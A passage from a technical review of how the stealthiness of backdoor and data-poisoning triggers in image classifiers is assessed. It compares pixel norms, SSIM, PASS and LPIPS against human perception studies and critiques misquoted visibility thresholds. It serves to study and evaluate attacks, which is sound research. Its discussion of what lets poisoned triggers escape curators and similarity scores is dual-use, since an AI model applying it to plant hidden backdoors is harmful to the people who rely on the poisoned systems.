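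The training cap could therefore be very small without weakening the attack much, because the attack relied mostly on the visible patch. A claim that this attack succeeds with changes of 8 grey levels would be badly misleading about the images that reach the model later, although it would be true of those a curator sees.

The right norm depends on who might inspect the images. A curator would see the training images, so the relevant measures are their norm and the poisoning rate. For an operator, the relevant norm is that of the test images, and the success rate must be measured on those same images after any compression or other processing they would normally go through. Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting effectiveness and stealth together, and warn against presenting an attack with a small trace and a low success rate as a stealthy success. The success rate was below 60% in 15 of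 their 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate.

A complete claim about Narcissus on CIFAR-10 would be that the attack succeeds 98.9% of the time when it changes 0.3% of the training images by up to 16 grey levels and test images by up to 48. On CIFAR-100, with the same poisoning rate and limits, it succeeds 33.1% of the time.

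## Whether pixel norms predict what people notice

A small budget is evidence of stealth only if people miss the changes that stay within it. Sen and colleagues turned this assumption into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. They imagined an ideal observer whose perception is the median of the population's. According to the hypothesis, there is a single value of $p$ for which every image $x$ has a threshold $r(x)$, such that the observer

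- sees no difference whenever $\|\delta\|_p < r(x)$, and
- notices a difference whenever $\|\delta\|_p \ge r(x)$.

The threshold can vary between images, and may be higher for a busy photograph than for a plain one. Within one image, though, it has to be the same for every kind of change, so a patch, a warp and a faint blend should all become visible at the same norm.

Psychologists call such a threshold a just noticeable difference. *Learning to Observe* (2019) defines it as the amount of change an observer needs to notice a difference reliably. "Reliably" matters because an observer may notice a faint change on one occasion but miss it on the next.

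The hypothesis fails if people notice some changes below the threshold, since a small norm then doesn't guarantee stealth. It also fails if they miss some changes above the threshold, because a trigger with a large norm may then go unnoticed.

### Raising a change until people notice it

Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with 268,203 values each, and prepared ten patterns of change for each photograph. Eight were simple patterns that alter a chosen number of values, from one to all 268,203, by the same amount. They brighten values darker than mid-grey and darken the rest, so no value needs clipping. The other two were noise-like patterns from standard adversarial attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD).

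Participants started from the clean photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change, one grey level at a time for the simple patterns. They could step back to the original at any time, and they submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The analysis includes only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four checks.

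The L1 norm did not predict when participants noticed a change, because the median L1 at that point differed widely between patterns on the same photograph. For the panda, it was about 1,069,000 for the FGSM noise and 8,900 for a change to 96 scattered pixels, measured on the scale from 0 to 255. The medians for L2 and L-infinity also differed widely between patterns. The table gives the medians on the scale from 0 to 1.

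| Norm | Photograph | Pattern with the higher norm | Pattern with the lower norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | panda | FGSM noise: 4,190 | 96 scattered pixels: 35 |
| L2 | macaw | every value in the picture: 17.3 | PGD noise: 4.1 |
| L-infinity | cat | 8 × 12 rectangle: 0.137 | 101 × 101 square: 0.047 |

If each pair of patterns had the same distribution of norms, differences this large would occur in fewer than one in a trillion such experiments. L0 fails to predict visibility for a simpler reason: participants could not see most patterns until they made them stronger, and strengthening a pattern does not change its L0 norm.

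### Why no value of p works

These results rule out four norms, but $p$ could take any other value. Sen and colleagues therefore looked for a test that works without knowing $p$. If a pattern changes $k$ values by the same amount $a$, its norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,k^{1/p}$$

Two patterns that change the same number of values at the same strength have the same norm for every $p$. Under the hypothesis, people should therefore notice both at the same strength.

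Pixel norms did not predict what people noticed in the cat photograph. Both patterns altered 288 red values. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 grey levels when these values were at random points, and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At a strength of 50, most participants would therefore have seen the change around the eyes and missed the scattered one. The two changes have equal norms for every $p$, so no threshold on any of these norms can separate them correctly.

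Colour produced a similar gap on the panda. The median was 57.5 grey levels when the 288 values were the red channel of 288 scattered pixels, but 31 when they were all three colour channels of 96 scattered pixels.

Another comparison contradicts the hypothesis even more directly. On the panda picture, the median strength at which people noticed a change was 6 grey levels for a square in the middle and 9.5 for the whole picture. The hypothesis predicts the opposite order, because altering more values by the same amount can only make a norm larger. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's outline stood out against the black and white animal.

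In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino and colleagues (2017) measured thresholds with a method that depends less on when each participant decides to stop. They showed a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order with a half-second blank between them, and asked which looked more distorted. The threshold was the strength at which a participant chose correctly 75% of the time. They used six photographs and tested the patterns that various models of vision predicted would be easiest and hardest to see. At any given strength, all the patterns had the same L2 norm, so their thresholds would have been equal if L2 determined visibility. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) recounts that people's judgements of how severe these distortions were "varied substantially".

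### Why the 3-norm came closest

A measure that is wrong in principle can still be a useful approximation. Sen and colleagues compared how much different measures varied across the pictures that participants had submitted as just noticeably different. The 3-norm varied less than every other pixel norm and the alternatives they tried, including SSIM.

Three of the panda patterns help explain why. The table gives the median strength at which participants noticed each one and the resulting norms on the scale from 0 to 1.

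| Pattern | Values changed | Strength (grey levels) | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 35 | 2.06 | 0.80 | 0.122 |
| Square in the middle | 30,603 | 6 | 720 | 4.12 | 0.74 | 0.024 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 9,992 | 19.3 | 2.40 | 0.037 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

A perfect measure would give the same number for all three patterns. People notice a change at a lower strength when it covers more of the picture, so L-infinity, which does not depend on coverage, is too high for the scattered pixels. But L1 gives coverage far too much weight. If a pattern changes 1,000 times as many values at the same strength, L1 becomes 1,000 times as large, L2 about 32 times and L3 10 times. A modest effect of coverage best fitted the results of this experiment.

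The best value of $p$ may not be exactly 3. For the three patterns in the table, a 4-norm would do slightly better. To compare measures with different scales, Sen and colleagues divided each one by its value for the whole photograph, and they left out trials in which participants gave up without seeing anything. Other choices might have led to a somewhat different $p$. A better $p$ also doesn't solve the problem, because the 3-norm of the whole-picture change is still three times that of the square when people notice them. The patterns on the cat differ by the same factor of 1.7 in every norm.

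### Equal norms that change what people see

People may notice that a picture looks odd long before they mistake its subject. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a change within a published norm limit could make people mislabel an image. They asked 399 people to choose the best label for small images. One group saw clean images, another saw images altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well.

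| Size of the change | Clean images named correctly | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand to mislead people, changing an average of 4.5% of the pixels. The attack that fooled only the network changed slightly more, 4.9%. Participants were nearly as confident about the digits they got wrong as about the clean ones. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, an algorithm made the altered image either more or less similar in structure to the original while keeping the norm within the same limit.

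Sharif and colleagues looked for images that would mislead people, so their figures don't describe a typical attack. They stress that published attacks may well be invisible, but for reasons other than the limit on the norm. They also acknowledge that a lower limit might make it impossible to mislead people, but it might also stop the attack from fooling the network.

The problem can arise without anyone designing the images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched a collection of handwritten digits for the closest pairs of different digits. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an L1 distance of 19.9 and an L2 distance of 3.21. That L2 distance is below the 5 that Li and colleagues treated as difficult for people to perceive, even though the images show different digits. Under each of L0, L1 and L2, some pairs of different digits were also closer together than a digit and a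 noisy copy of itself.

### Norms as a way of ranking images

Norms seem to predict people's judgments better when researchers ask only which of two changes is larger. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 people ten small pictures, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's by 0.73 choices, while a selection based on L1 differed by 1.18.

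Salamati and colleagues conclude that L1 ranks images differently from people, but the gap is small on these pictures. After allowing for the fact that each participant's own choices count towards the group average, two participants agreed on about 4.2 of their five picks, and a participant and L1 agreed on about 3.8. Two random selections of five from the 20 versions would share 1.25 on average. The altered versions of each picture came from a single search, which had already been steered towards versions that a person thought looked close to the original.

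Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, altered 12 photographs with six adversarial attacks at five strengths each, making 360 images. Eighteen people in a laboratory with controlled lighting and a fixed viewing distance saw each image beside its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The table gives the rank correlation between each norm's ranking of the images and the ranking by average human score, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

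| Norm | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| L2 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues claim in their abstract that pixel norms "do not correlate with human judgment", which is too strong for L2. Only one of the 15 other measures they tested ranked the images better than L2 did. PSNR matched L2 exactly, as it must for images of the same size.

Still, the result doesn't show that L2 measures visibility well. The changes ranged from invisible to severe, and the attacks computed all the patterns from the same network, so any number that tends to rise with the strength of the attack will rank most of these images correctly. Even L0 scored 0.915, probably because stronger attacks altered more values.

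Sen and colleagues gave norms a much harder test, using patterns that differed widely in shape and looking only at the point where each became visible. Their test is closer to judging a stealth claim, which requires knowing whether people would see a particular trigger and may involve comparing it with a completely different one.

### What a norm leaves out

A norm depends only on the sizes of the changes. It stays the same if we rearrange the entries of $\delta$, move them from one colour channel to another, or put a different picture underneath. Human vision is sensitive to all of these differences.

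**Position.** People look at some parts of a picture more than others, which is probably why participants noticed the change around the cat's eyes earlier. According to *Learning to Observe*, attention matters particularly for distortions confined to one area. A small patch could therefore be easier to miss in a corner than on a face, even if it changes the pixel values by the same amounts in both places.

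Noise is much easier to see on a plain background than on a textured one, because existing detail hides it, an effect vision scientists call masking. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses masking to hide identifying marks in pictures. For each pixel, a formula estimates the largest change that people would miss, based on the brightness of the surrounding area and how sharply it varies. The watermark is then strong in foliage and weak in a clear sky. Moving all the watermark's energy into the sky would make it easier to see without changing its L2 norm.

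**Colour.** The same watermarking method allows larger changes in blue than in red or green, because the eye is less sensitive to blue. Swapping a perturbation's red and blue channels leaves its pixel norms unchanged but may affect whether someone sees it.

**Spatial frequency** is how rapidly a pattern alternates across the picture. A soft shadow has a low spatial frequency and a fine chessboard has a high one. People are more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and from far enough away the squares of a fine chessboard merge into grey. On the macaw photograph, participants noticed the PGD noise when its typical change was about 2 grey levels, but noticed the whole-picture change only at about 8.5. Neighbouring pixels in the whole-picture change mostly shift together, so the picture loses contrast without becoming grainy.

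Borji points out that pixels on edges and in eye-catching regions matter more than others, and that erasing a few important edges can alter what people perceive while changing the norm only slightly. Borji compares judging a pixel's exact brightness to judging the exact temperature of water with a finger. Our eyes are much better at comparing neighbouring areas. This fits Sen and colleagues' explanation for the panda image, where a square with a visible outline was easier to notice than a change to the whole picture.

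**Small movements.** If a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. On a CIFAR-10 image, this change has an L2 norm of √3,072 ≈ 55.4, the largest possible, but the picture still shows the same stripes.

Ordinary photographs show a milder version of the same effect. Sharif and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 images, one of a dog and one of a horse, that each look much the same as before after a slight shift and rotation. This changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image, with an L2 of at least 15.8 and an L-infinity of at least 0.87. An L2 of 15.8 corresponds to a PSNR of 10.9 dB, lower than the 14.9 dB of the Narcissus trigger at test time. Norms may likewise make a warp seem more visible than it is.

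### When a larger norm does mean a more visible change

The case for norms is much stronger when the image and the kind of perturbation stay the same. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested one kind of adversarial noise at four strengths, with L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. They showed 330 people photographs of birds, one at a time, and asked whether each had been altered. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and one at each strength, for a total of 50 images.

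Participants mostly missed changes of 1 or 2 grey levels. A majority noticed changes of 4 levels, and over 80% noticed changes of 8. Four fifths of the images were altered, so someone who called every image altered would have scored well on the stronger noise. But participants rarely flagged the faintest noise, which suggests that few did this.

The threshold of about 4 grey levels agrees well with Sen and colleagues' results for the panda, where the median participant noticed FGSM noise at an average change of about 4. A limit of 1 or 2 grey levels looks like reasonable evidence that most people would miss noise of this kind, but a limit of 8 does not.

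Detection rates measured for one attack don't hold for others at the same pixel limit. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes a second test with people, in which participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean pictures. They identified 27.4% of the altered pictures when the limit was 8 grey levels and 42% when it was 16. The stronger version was again easier to see, but people caught it less often at 16 grey levels than Redgrave and Czajka's participants caught theirs at 8. The two tests also used different pictures and instructions, so the pattern of the noise may not explain the whole gap.

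*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also uses a limit of 8 grey levels, and describes the change as perceptible on close inspection in a minority of pictures.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) compared different kinds of image change in a single study. Participants saw an original and an altered picture together for three seconds, then chose which was realistic. If people can't tell, they choose the altered picture half the time. The L2 figures in the table appear to be scaled for image size, since they are too small to be ordinary norms for photographs.

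| Change | L2 (scaled) | L-infinity | Altered picture chosen as realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weak | 0.030 | 0.051 | 49.7% |
| Noise, stronger | 0.118 | 0.21 | 35.5% |
| Noise, strongest | 0.119 | 0.347 | 33.2% |
| Texture from another picture | 0.041 | 0.198 | 43.3% |
| New colours | 0.071 | 0.448 | 47.3% |

As the noise grew stronger, people chose the altered picture less often. But the recoloured pictures looked more realistic than those with the strongest noise, despite a larger L-infinity norm, and more realistic than those with added texture, despite a larger L2 norm. The recolouring method avoids objects whose colour people can predict, such as a grey road, and mainly changes things like umbrellas that could be any colour. Bhattad and colleagues also tested an attack that slightly moves pixels, and people chose its pictures 47.0% of the time.

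A norm could still serve as a limit if people set the limit separately for each kind of change. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) did this with a panel of six US election security experts, who looked at physical examples from several attacks at various strengths and voted on which levels were imperceptible. They accepted changes of up to 16 grey levels from an attack limited only by L-infinity, but up to 64 from one that also limited the number of altered pixels. They also chose an L1 limit of 20 and an L2 limit of 2. Six people set these limits for one type of image, so another study can't simply reuse them, but it could repeat the procedure.

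### From these experiments to backdoor triggers

Most of the experiments used few pictures. Sen and colleagues used three, Berardino and colleagues six, Salamati and colleagues ten, and Fezza and colleagues twelve. A single clear counterexample can refute a hypothesis about every image, but these samples are too small to estimate how often a norm would mislead someone in practice or to find a threshold that works for a whole dataset.

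Participants could often compare the altered picture with the original, which a curator cannot do. Sen and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their study. Without the original, a change would probably have to be larger for people to notice it, particularly if the altered picture is still plausible. Someone might spot a slightly rotated dog or a repainted umbrella when comparing the picture with the original, but have no reason to suspect either picture alone. Redgrave and Czajka showed images one at a time, which is closer to what a curator sees, though each participant also saw the clean version of every photograph at some point in the survey.

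Participants also knew they were looking for alterations. Redgrave and Czajka even showed them examples of clean and altered pictures beforehand. A curator checking labels would be less alert, so the thresholds from these studies may be lower than those for routine inspection. Sharif and colleagues, by contrast, only asked participants to name the object, as an annotator would, so some participants may have noticed something odd without reporting it.

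The changes were adversarial noise, artificial test patterns or edits designed to fool an ordinary classifier, though some resemble backdoor triggers. The small rectangle that Sen and colleagues placed on the cat is like a faint patch, and the median participant noticed it at 35 grey levels. The *BadNets*-style patch that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 changes some values by more than 200, but it covers fewer pixels in a much smaller picture. It also stays in a fixed position, which a curator might recognise after seeing several images. None of these experiments tested whether such repetition reveals a trigger.

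## Structural and learned similarity scores as substitutes for norms

A pixel norm does not depend on where the changes fall or on the underlying image. Two popular scores take both into account. SSIM (structural similarity) compares small areas of the clean and poisoned images, and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a neural network's responses to the two images. Like norms, both scores need the clean original, which a curator usually lacks.

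In 2019, Li and colleagues defined the invisibility of backdoor triggers using two scores, LPIPS and PASS (a variant of SSIM). When they hid longer texts in CIFAR-10 images, PASS fell and the attack success rate rose. Current papers often report such scores alongside norms. Tajalli and colleagues list SSIM and LPIPS with L1, L2, L-infinity, MSE and PSNR. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for alternative triggers (new patterns that activate an existing backdoor). They limited the triggers by L-infinity, then scored them with SSIM and LPIPS.

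### How SSIM and PASS work

SSIM divides both images into small windows and compares each window with its counterpart. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of the pixel values in the clean window, $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ the same for the poisoned window, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between them. The comparison has three parts:

$$\text{brightness} = \frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1}, \qquad \text{contrast} = \frac{2\sigma\sigma' + C_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2}, \qquad \text{structure} = \frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_3}{\sigma\sigma' + C_3}$$

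The brightness term equals 1 only when the two windows match in brightness, and the contrast term only when they match in contrast, because $2ab$ is smaller than $a^2 + b^2$ unless $a = b$. The structure term is close to an ordinary correlation, so it can fall to about −1 if light and dark swap places. The constants, which are 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. SSIM multiplies the three terms, sometimes with exponents that give them different weights, and averages the result over all windows.

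Three changes illustrate what this adds. Each moves every value in a window by 8 grey levels, so all three have the same L2 and L-infinity norms. The exponents are all 1.

| Change | Clean window | SSIM of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value | plain mid-grey | 0.998 |
| Chessboard, alternately up and down | plain mid-grey | 0.48 |
| Chessboard, alternately up and down | strong texture (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.99 |

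The chessboard scores badly on the plain window because it adds contrast where there was none, but it adds little to the contrast already present in the textured window. SSIM therefore captures some of the masking that norms miss.

It handles movement poorly. For the shifted black and white stripes described earlier, SSIM falls almost to −1. PASS (perceptual adversarial similarity score) corrects for this by aligning the images before comparing them:

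$$\text{PASS}(x, x') = \text{SSIM}(\psi(x, x'),\, x')$$

Here $\psi$ applies a homography, a single shift, rotation or change of perspective, to bring $x$ as close as possible to $x'$. The striped pictures then match except at one edge. For a trigger that leaves the picture in place, such as Li and colleagues' hidden text, PASS should be nearly the same as SSIM. The *WaNet* warp bends different parts of the picture in different directions, so a single homography can undo only part of it.

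### How LPIPS works

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS. The calculation has five steps:

1. Feed both images into a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the output of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at each position.
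2. Scale the list at each position to a length of 1.
3. Subtract one image's lists from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Square the results, add them up at each position, and average over the positions in the layer.
5. Add up the averages from all the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the scaled lists, $w_l$ for the weights of layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ for the height and width of its grid:

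$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}'^l_{hw}) \right\|_2^2$$

Identical images score 0, and there is no fixed maximum.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to predict human judgements, leaving the network itself unchanged. They showed people a 64 × 64 crop from a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, warps and chessboard artefacts, but not a small pasted square like the *BadNets* trigger.

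Even without fitted weights, the networks agreed with individual human answers 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. People don't always agree with each other, so the best achievable figure was about 73.9%. The networks closed up to about half the gap between L2 and that limit, while SSIM did no better than L2. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM wasn't designed for distortions that move parts of the picture, which were common in their data.

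They also ran a test more relevant to stealth, showing people two crops for a second each and asking whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test generally did well on the other. But people called only 27.9% of the distorted pairs "same", so most of the distortions were clearly visible.

The choice of network matters too. Zhang and colleagues concluded that features better suited to classification also match human judgement better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues in which better classifiers could match human judgement less well. Computing LPIPS with a newer, more accurate classifier therefore doesn't necessarily give a better measure.

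### Evidence for and against

The best evidence for LPIPS on deliberately altered images comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They altered photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with seven adversarial attacks at three strengths each. The attacks included noise, recolouring, small movements of pixels and changes to the JPEG encoding. Participants saw the original and the altered picture for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

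For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS with the share of image pairs that people called different. LPIPS with AlexNet features had a correlation of 0.94, the highest of any measure they tried. Even an untrained network gave a higher correlation than L2.

Sen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They let participants strengthen a change until they noticed it, and in the resulting data neither SSIM nor a distance between deep-network features matched human perception. The network distance was cruder than LPIPS, so its failure doesn't directly refute LPIPS. The two studies also tested different claims, so both results can hold.

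A high correlation means that attacks with a larger average score tend to be more visible. Sen and colleagues asked for much more, namely that all kinds of change become noticeable at the same score. A measure can pass the easier test and fail the harder one, as LPIPS does within Laidlaw and colleagues' own results. Two of their attacks, PPGD and LPA, look for the most damaging change within a fixed LPIPS limit:

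| LPIPS limit | PPGD pairs called "different" | LPA pairs called "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

Visibility rises with the limit for both attacks, which strengthens the correlation. Yet at a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. Some of this difference may arise because one attack came closer to the limit.

Averaging also makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single pictures. The correlation rests on at most 21 points, one for each attack at each strength, and each point averages over many photographs. This largely cancels out the errors on individual pictures, which matter to a curator who has to judge each picture separately.

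The kinds of change also differed. Sen and colleagues included changes confined to small areas, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues left out patch attacks because patches may be visible and so fall outside the category they wanted to study. Their result therefore supports using LPIPS to compare noise, recolouring and slight movement over a whole photograph, but not to compare any of these with a pasted square.

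### A patch and a warp with the same score

Tajalli and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.0044 for a *BadNets* patch and 0.0043 for a *WaNet* warp on CIFAR-10. The scores are also close on Tiny-ImageNet (0.042 and 0.040) and Imagenette (0.015 and 0.014). Judging by LPIPS alone, the two triggers should be about equally hard to see.

In *WaNet*'s human test, however, people caught patches far more often than warps. This suggests that equal LPIPS scores are poor evidence of equal visibility, although the two studies used different datasets and patches and so don't directly contradict each other. One likely reason is that people can learn to look for the same square in the same corner, while LPIPS scores each pair of images separately.

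SSIM does not rank the two triggers consistently. The warp scores higher on CIFAR-10 (0.978 against 0.956), the patch scores higher on Tiny-ImageNet (0.96 against 0.93), and both score 0.981 on Imagenette.

Nor do the scores carry over well from one paper to another. Abad and colleagues measured the same three types of trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | SSIM, Tajalli | SSIM, Abad | LPIPS, Tajalli | LPIPS, Abad |
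|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.0044 | 0.018 |
| Blended pattern | 0.784 | 0.495 | 0.0483 | 0.019 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 0.978 | 0.943 | 0.0043 | 0.007 |

Tajalli and colleagues report an LPIPS distance from the original image that is eleven times as large for the blended pattern as for the patch. Abad and colleagues report nearly equal distances for those two triggers and a clearly smaller one for the warp. The triggers weren't identical across the two papers, and the feature networks or image preparation may also have differed. No formula converts LPIPS scores computed with one network into scores for another.

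### Where the cut-off of 0.5 comes from

A score would be more useful if it came with a threshold for visibility. Abad and colleagues (March 2026) give one for LPIPS, writing that values above 0.5 are "generally considered perceptible to humans". Their alternative triggers all score below 0.29, which they conclude is well within the limit.

They cite *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023), which attributes the figure to Laidlaw and colleagues. But that study doesn't show that changes become visible at 0.5, which was just the middle of the three limits set for PPGD and LPA. As the table above shows, people called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different at that limit. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so 9% is not far above the rate of false alarms. Even at a limit of 1, most answers were "same".

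The 0.5 limit also changed meaning between papers. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights and take the square root of the final sum, whereas the formula in *R-LPIPS* keeps the weights and has no square root. If all the weights were 1, a distance of 0.5 on Laidlaw and colleagues' scale would be 0.25 on the *R-LPIPS* scale. Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers, which score 0.278 to 0.287 on Tiny-ImageNet, would then be over the limit instead of well within it. The actual weights aren't all 1, so this conversion is only illustrative.

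A threshold from one network can't be applied to another without adjustment. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, and they halved the limit when they switched to ResNet-50.

Small images are a further problem. The human study behind the 0.5 used ImageNet photographs, and Zhang and colleagues fitted their weights on crops with four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues report an average distance of 1.13 over four standard attacks, using an AlexNet trained on that dataset. Tajalli and colleagues report 0.0029 for Grond, a clean-label attack that changes values by up to 9 grey levels. The attacks differ, but a gap of nearly 400 times is hard to explain unless the reported distances are also on very different scales.

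A cut-off of 0.5 on Tajalli and colleagues' scale would accept almost any trigger. None of the triggers they measured on CIFAR-100 scores above 0.17, not even DFST, which changes the average value by about 42 grey levels and has a PSNR of 13.5 dB.

Abad and colleagues' own figures show the same weakness. They describe the triggers of the Input-Aware attack as perceptible, citing an SSIM below 0.03 and an LPIPS of up to 0.59. The 0.59 is from Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the same attack has an LPIPS of 0.236 and an SSIM of 0.014, so the cut-off would pass a trigger with almost no similarity to the original as measured by SSIM.

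Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers have a similar conflict. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 grey levels, LPIPS is about 0.127 but SSIM is only about 0.25. This SSIM is suspiciously low, since Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.818 for the Narcissus training trigger, which moves nearly every value by 16 grey levels. Raising the limit from 8 to 32 also left LPIPS almost unchanged. Perhaps they computed the scores on normalised images. The figures can't support a claim of invisibility until someone explains the disagreement.

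A usable LPIPS cut-off would have to come from a test in which people look at images of the same size with similar triggers, and it would apply only to the version of LPIPS used in that test.

### How an average hides a patch

SSIM and LPIPS both average over the picture, so changes confined to a small area have less effect on the score. Suppose SSIM divides a 32 × 32 image into sixteen windows of 8 × 8 pixels, and a trigger falls entirely inside one of them. The other fifteen windows score 1, so even if that window scores 0, the average is 0.94. In a 64 × 64 image, with 64 windows, the average would be 0.98.

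The patch that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 has an SSIM of 0.956, which is an average over windows of the image. With sixteen non-overlapping windows, this could mean that every window scores 0.956, or that one scores about 0.30 and the rest are perfect. A patch changes only a small area, so its scores must be close to the second case. Most implementations use overlapping windows, which changes these numbers, but a high average can still hide low scores around the patch.

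The averaging can produce odd rankings. On CIFAR-10, Grond's faint noise has a lower SSIM (0.934) than the patch (0.956), although the patch's largest change is more than twenty times Grond's. LPIPS, on which a lower score means greater similarity, reverses the order, with 0.0029 for Grond and 0.0044 for the patch.

Enlarging the picture dilutes a patch's effect on LPIPS less predictably, because one position in a deep layer can depend on a large part of the picture. The fixed-size DFBA patch, whose PSNR rises with image size, has nearly the same LPIPS on CIFAR-10 (0.0017) as on the larger Imagenette pictures (0.0021). On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's, a DFBA patch with nearly the same norms scores 0.0077.

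Calculating SSIM already produces a score for every window, so a paper can report the lowest score alongside the average. Readers could then distinguish a patch that leaves fifteen windows untouched from a slight change across the whole image.

### When an attacker optimises against the score

Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, adversarial changes can mislead it too. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested this by searching for changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, that raised LPIPS as much as possible. Nearly all the altered ImageNet-100 photographs scored above 0.5.

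They take this as proof that LPIPS gave wrong scores, because they consider such changes nearly imperceptible. That premise is doubtful, since most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed adversarial noise of only 8 grey levels, and Laidlaw and colleagues' participants, who had one second to view each picture, noticed such noise 39% of the time. Some of the high scores may therefore have been right.

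Another of their experiments is more convincing because it uses human answers. They reused Zhang and colleagues' test, in which people chose which of two distorted crops was closer to the original, and altered one of the distorted crops by up to 8 grey levels to mislead LPIPS. On distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS's agreement with the human answers fell from 83.5% to 68.4%. People had judged the crops before the alteration, so the lower figure is valid only if the alteration wouldn't have changed their answers.

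R-LPIPS, the fix Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed, fits its weights on crops that contain such attacks. An attack then lowered agreement only from 83.0% to 74.8%.

A backdoor attacker would usually want a trigger that strongly affects the classifier but has a low LPIPS. The results for PPGD and LPA hint that people may still notice such a trigger. Both attacks searched under the same LPIPS limit of 0.5. Against classifiers hardened to each attack, LPA succeeded 98.4% of the time and PPGD 68.6%, but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. LPA seems to have found changes that people could see but that received too low an LPIPS score.

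When an attacker includes a similarity score in the quantity being optimised, the search keeps the changes that help the attack most for the smallest penalty. These are likely to include changes whose visibility the score underestimates. A low LPIPS is therefore weaker evidence of invisibility for a trigger optimised to have one than for a trigger designed without LPIPS. Scoring the finished images with a different network gives a somewhat more independent check, although two networks trained on similar photographs may underestimate the same changes.

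## Testing triggers on human inspectors

Researchers can show people clean and poisoned images and count their mistakes instead of computing a score. Attack papers usually report the result as a fooling rate, the share of wrong answers people give when asked which images are poisoned. That rate depends on the question as well as the trigger. People who guess at random are wrong 50% of the time when they judge images one at a time, and 80% of the time when they pick the one poisoned image out of five. A fooling rate therefore means little unless we compare it with the chance level for the question asked.

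### Judging traffic signs one at a time

Nguyen and Tran picked 25 images of traffic signs at random from a German dataset, made a poisoned copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught 40 people how the attack worked and what its traces looked like, then asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers for each of five triggers. In the table, the stripes are a faint wave pattern, and the reflection imitates a photograph taken through glass.

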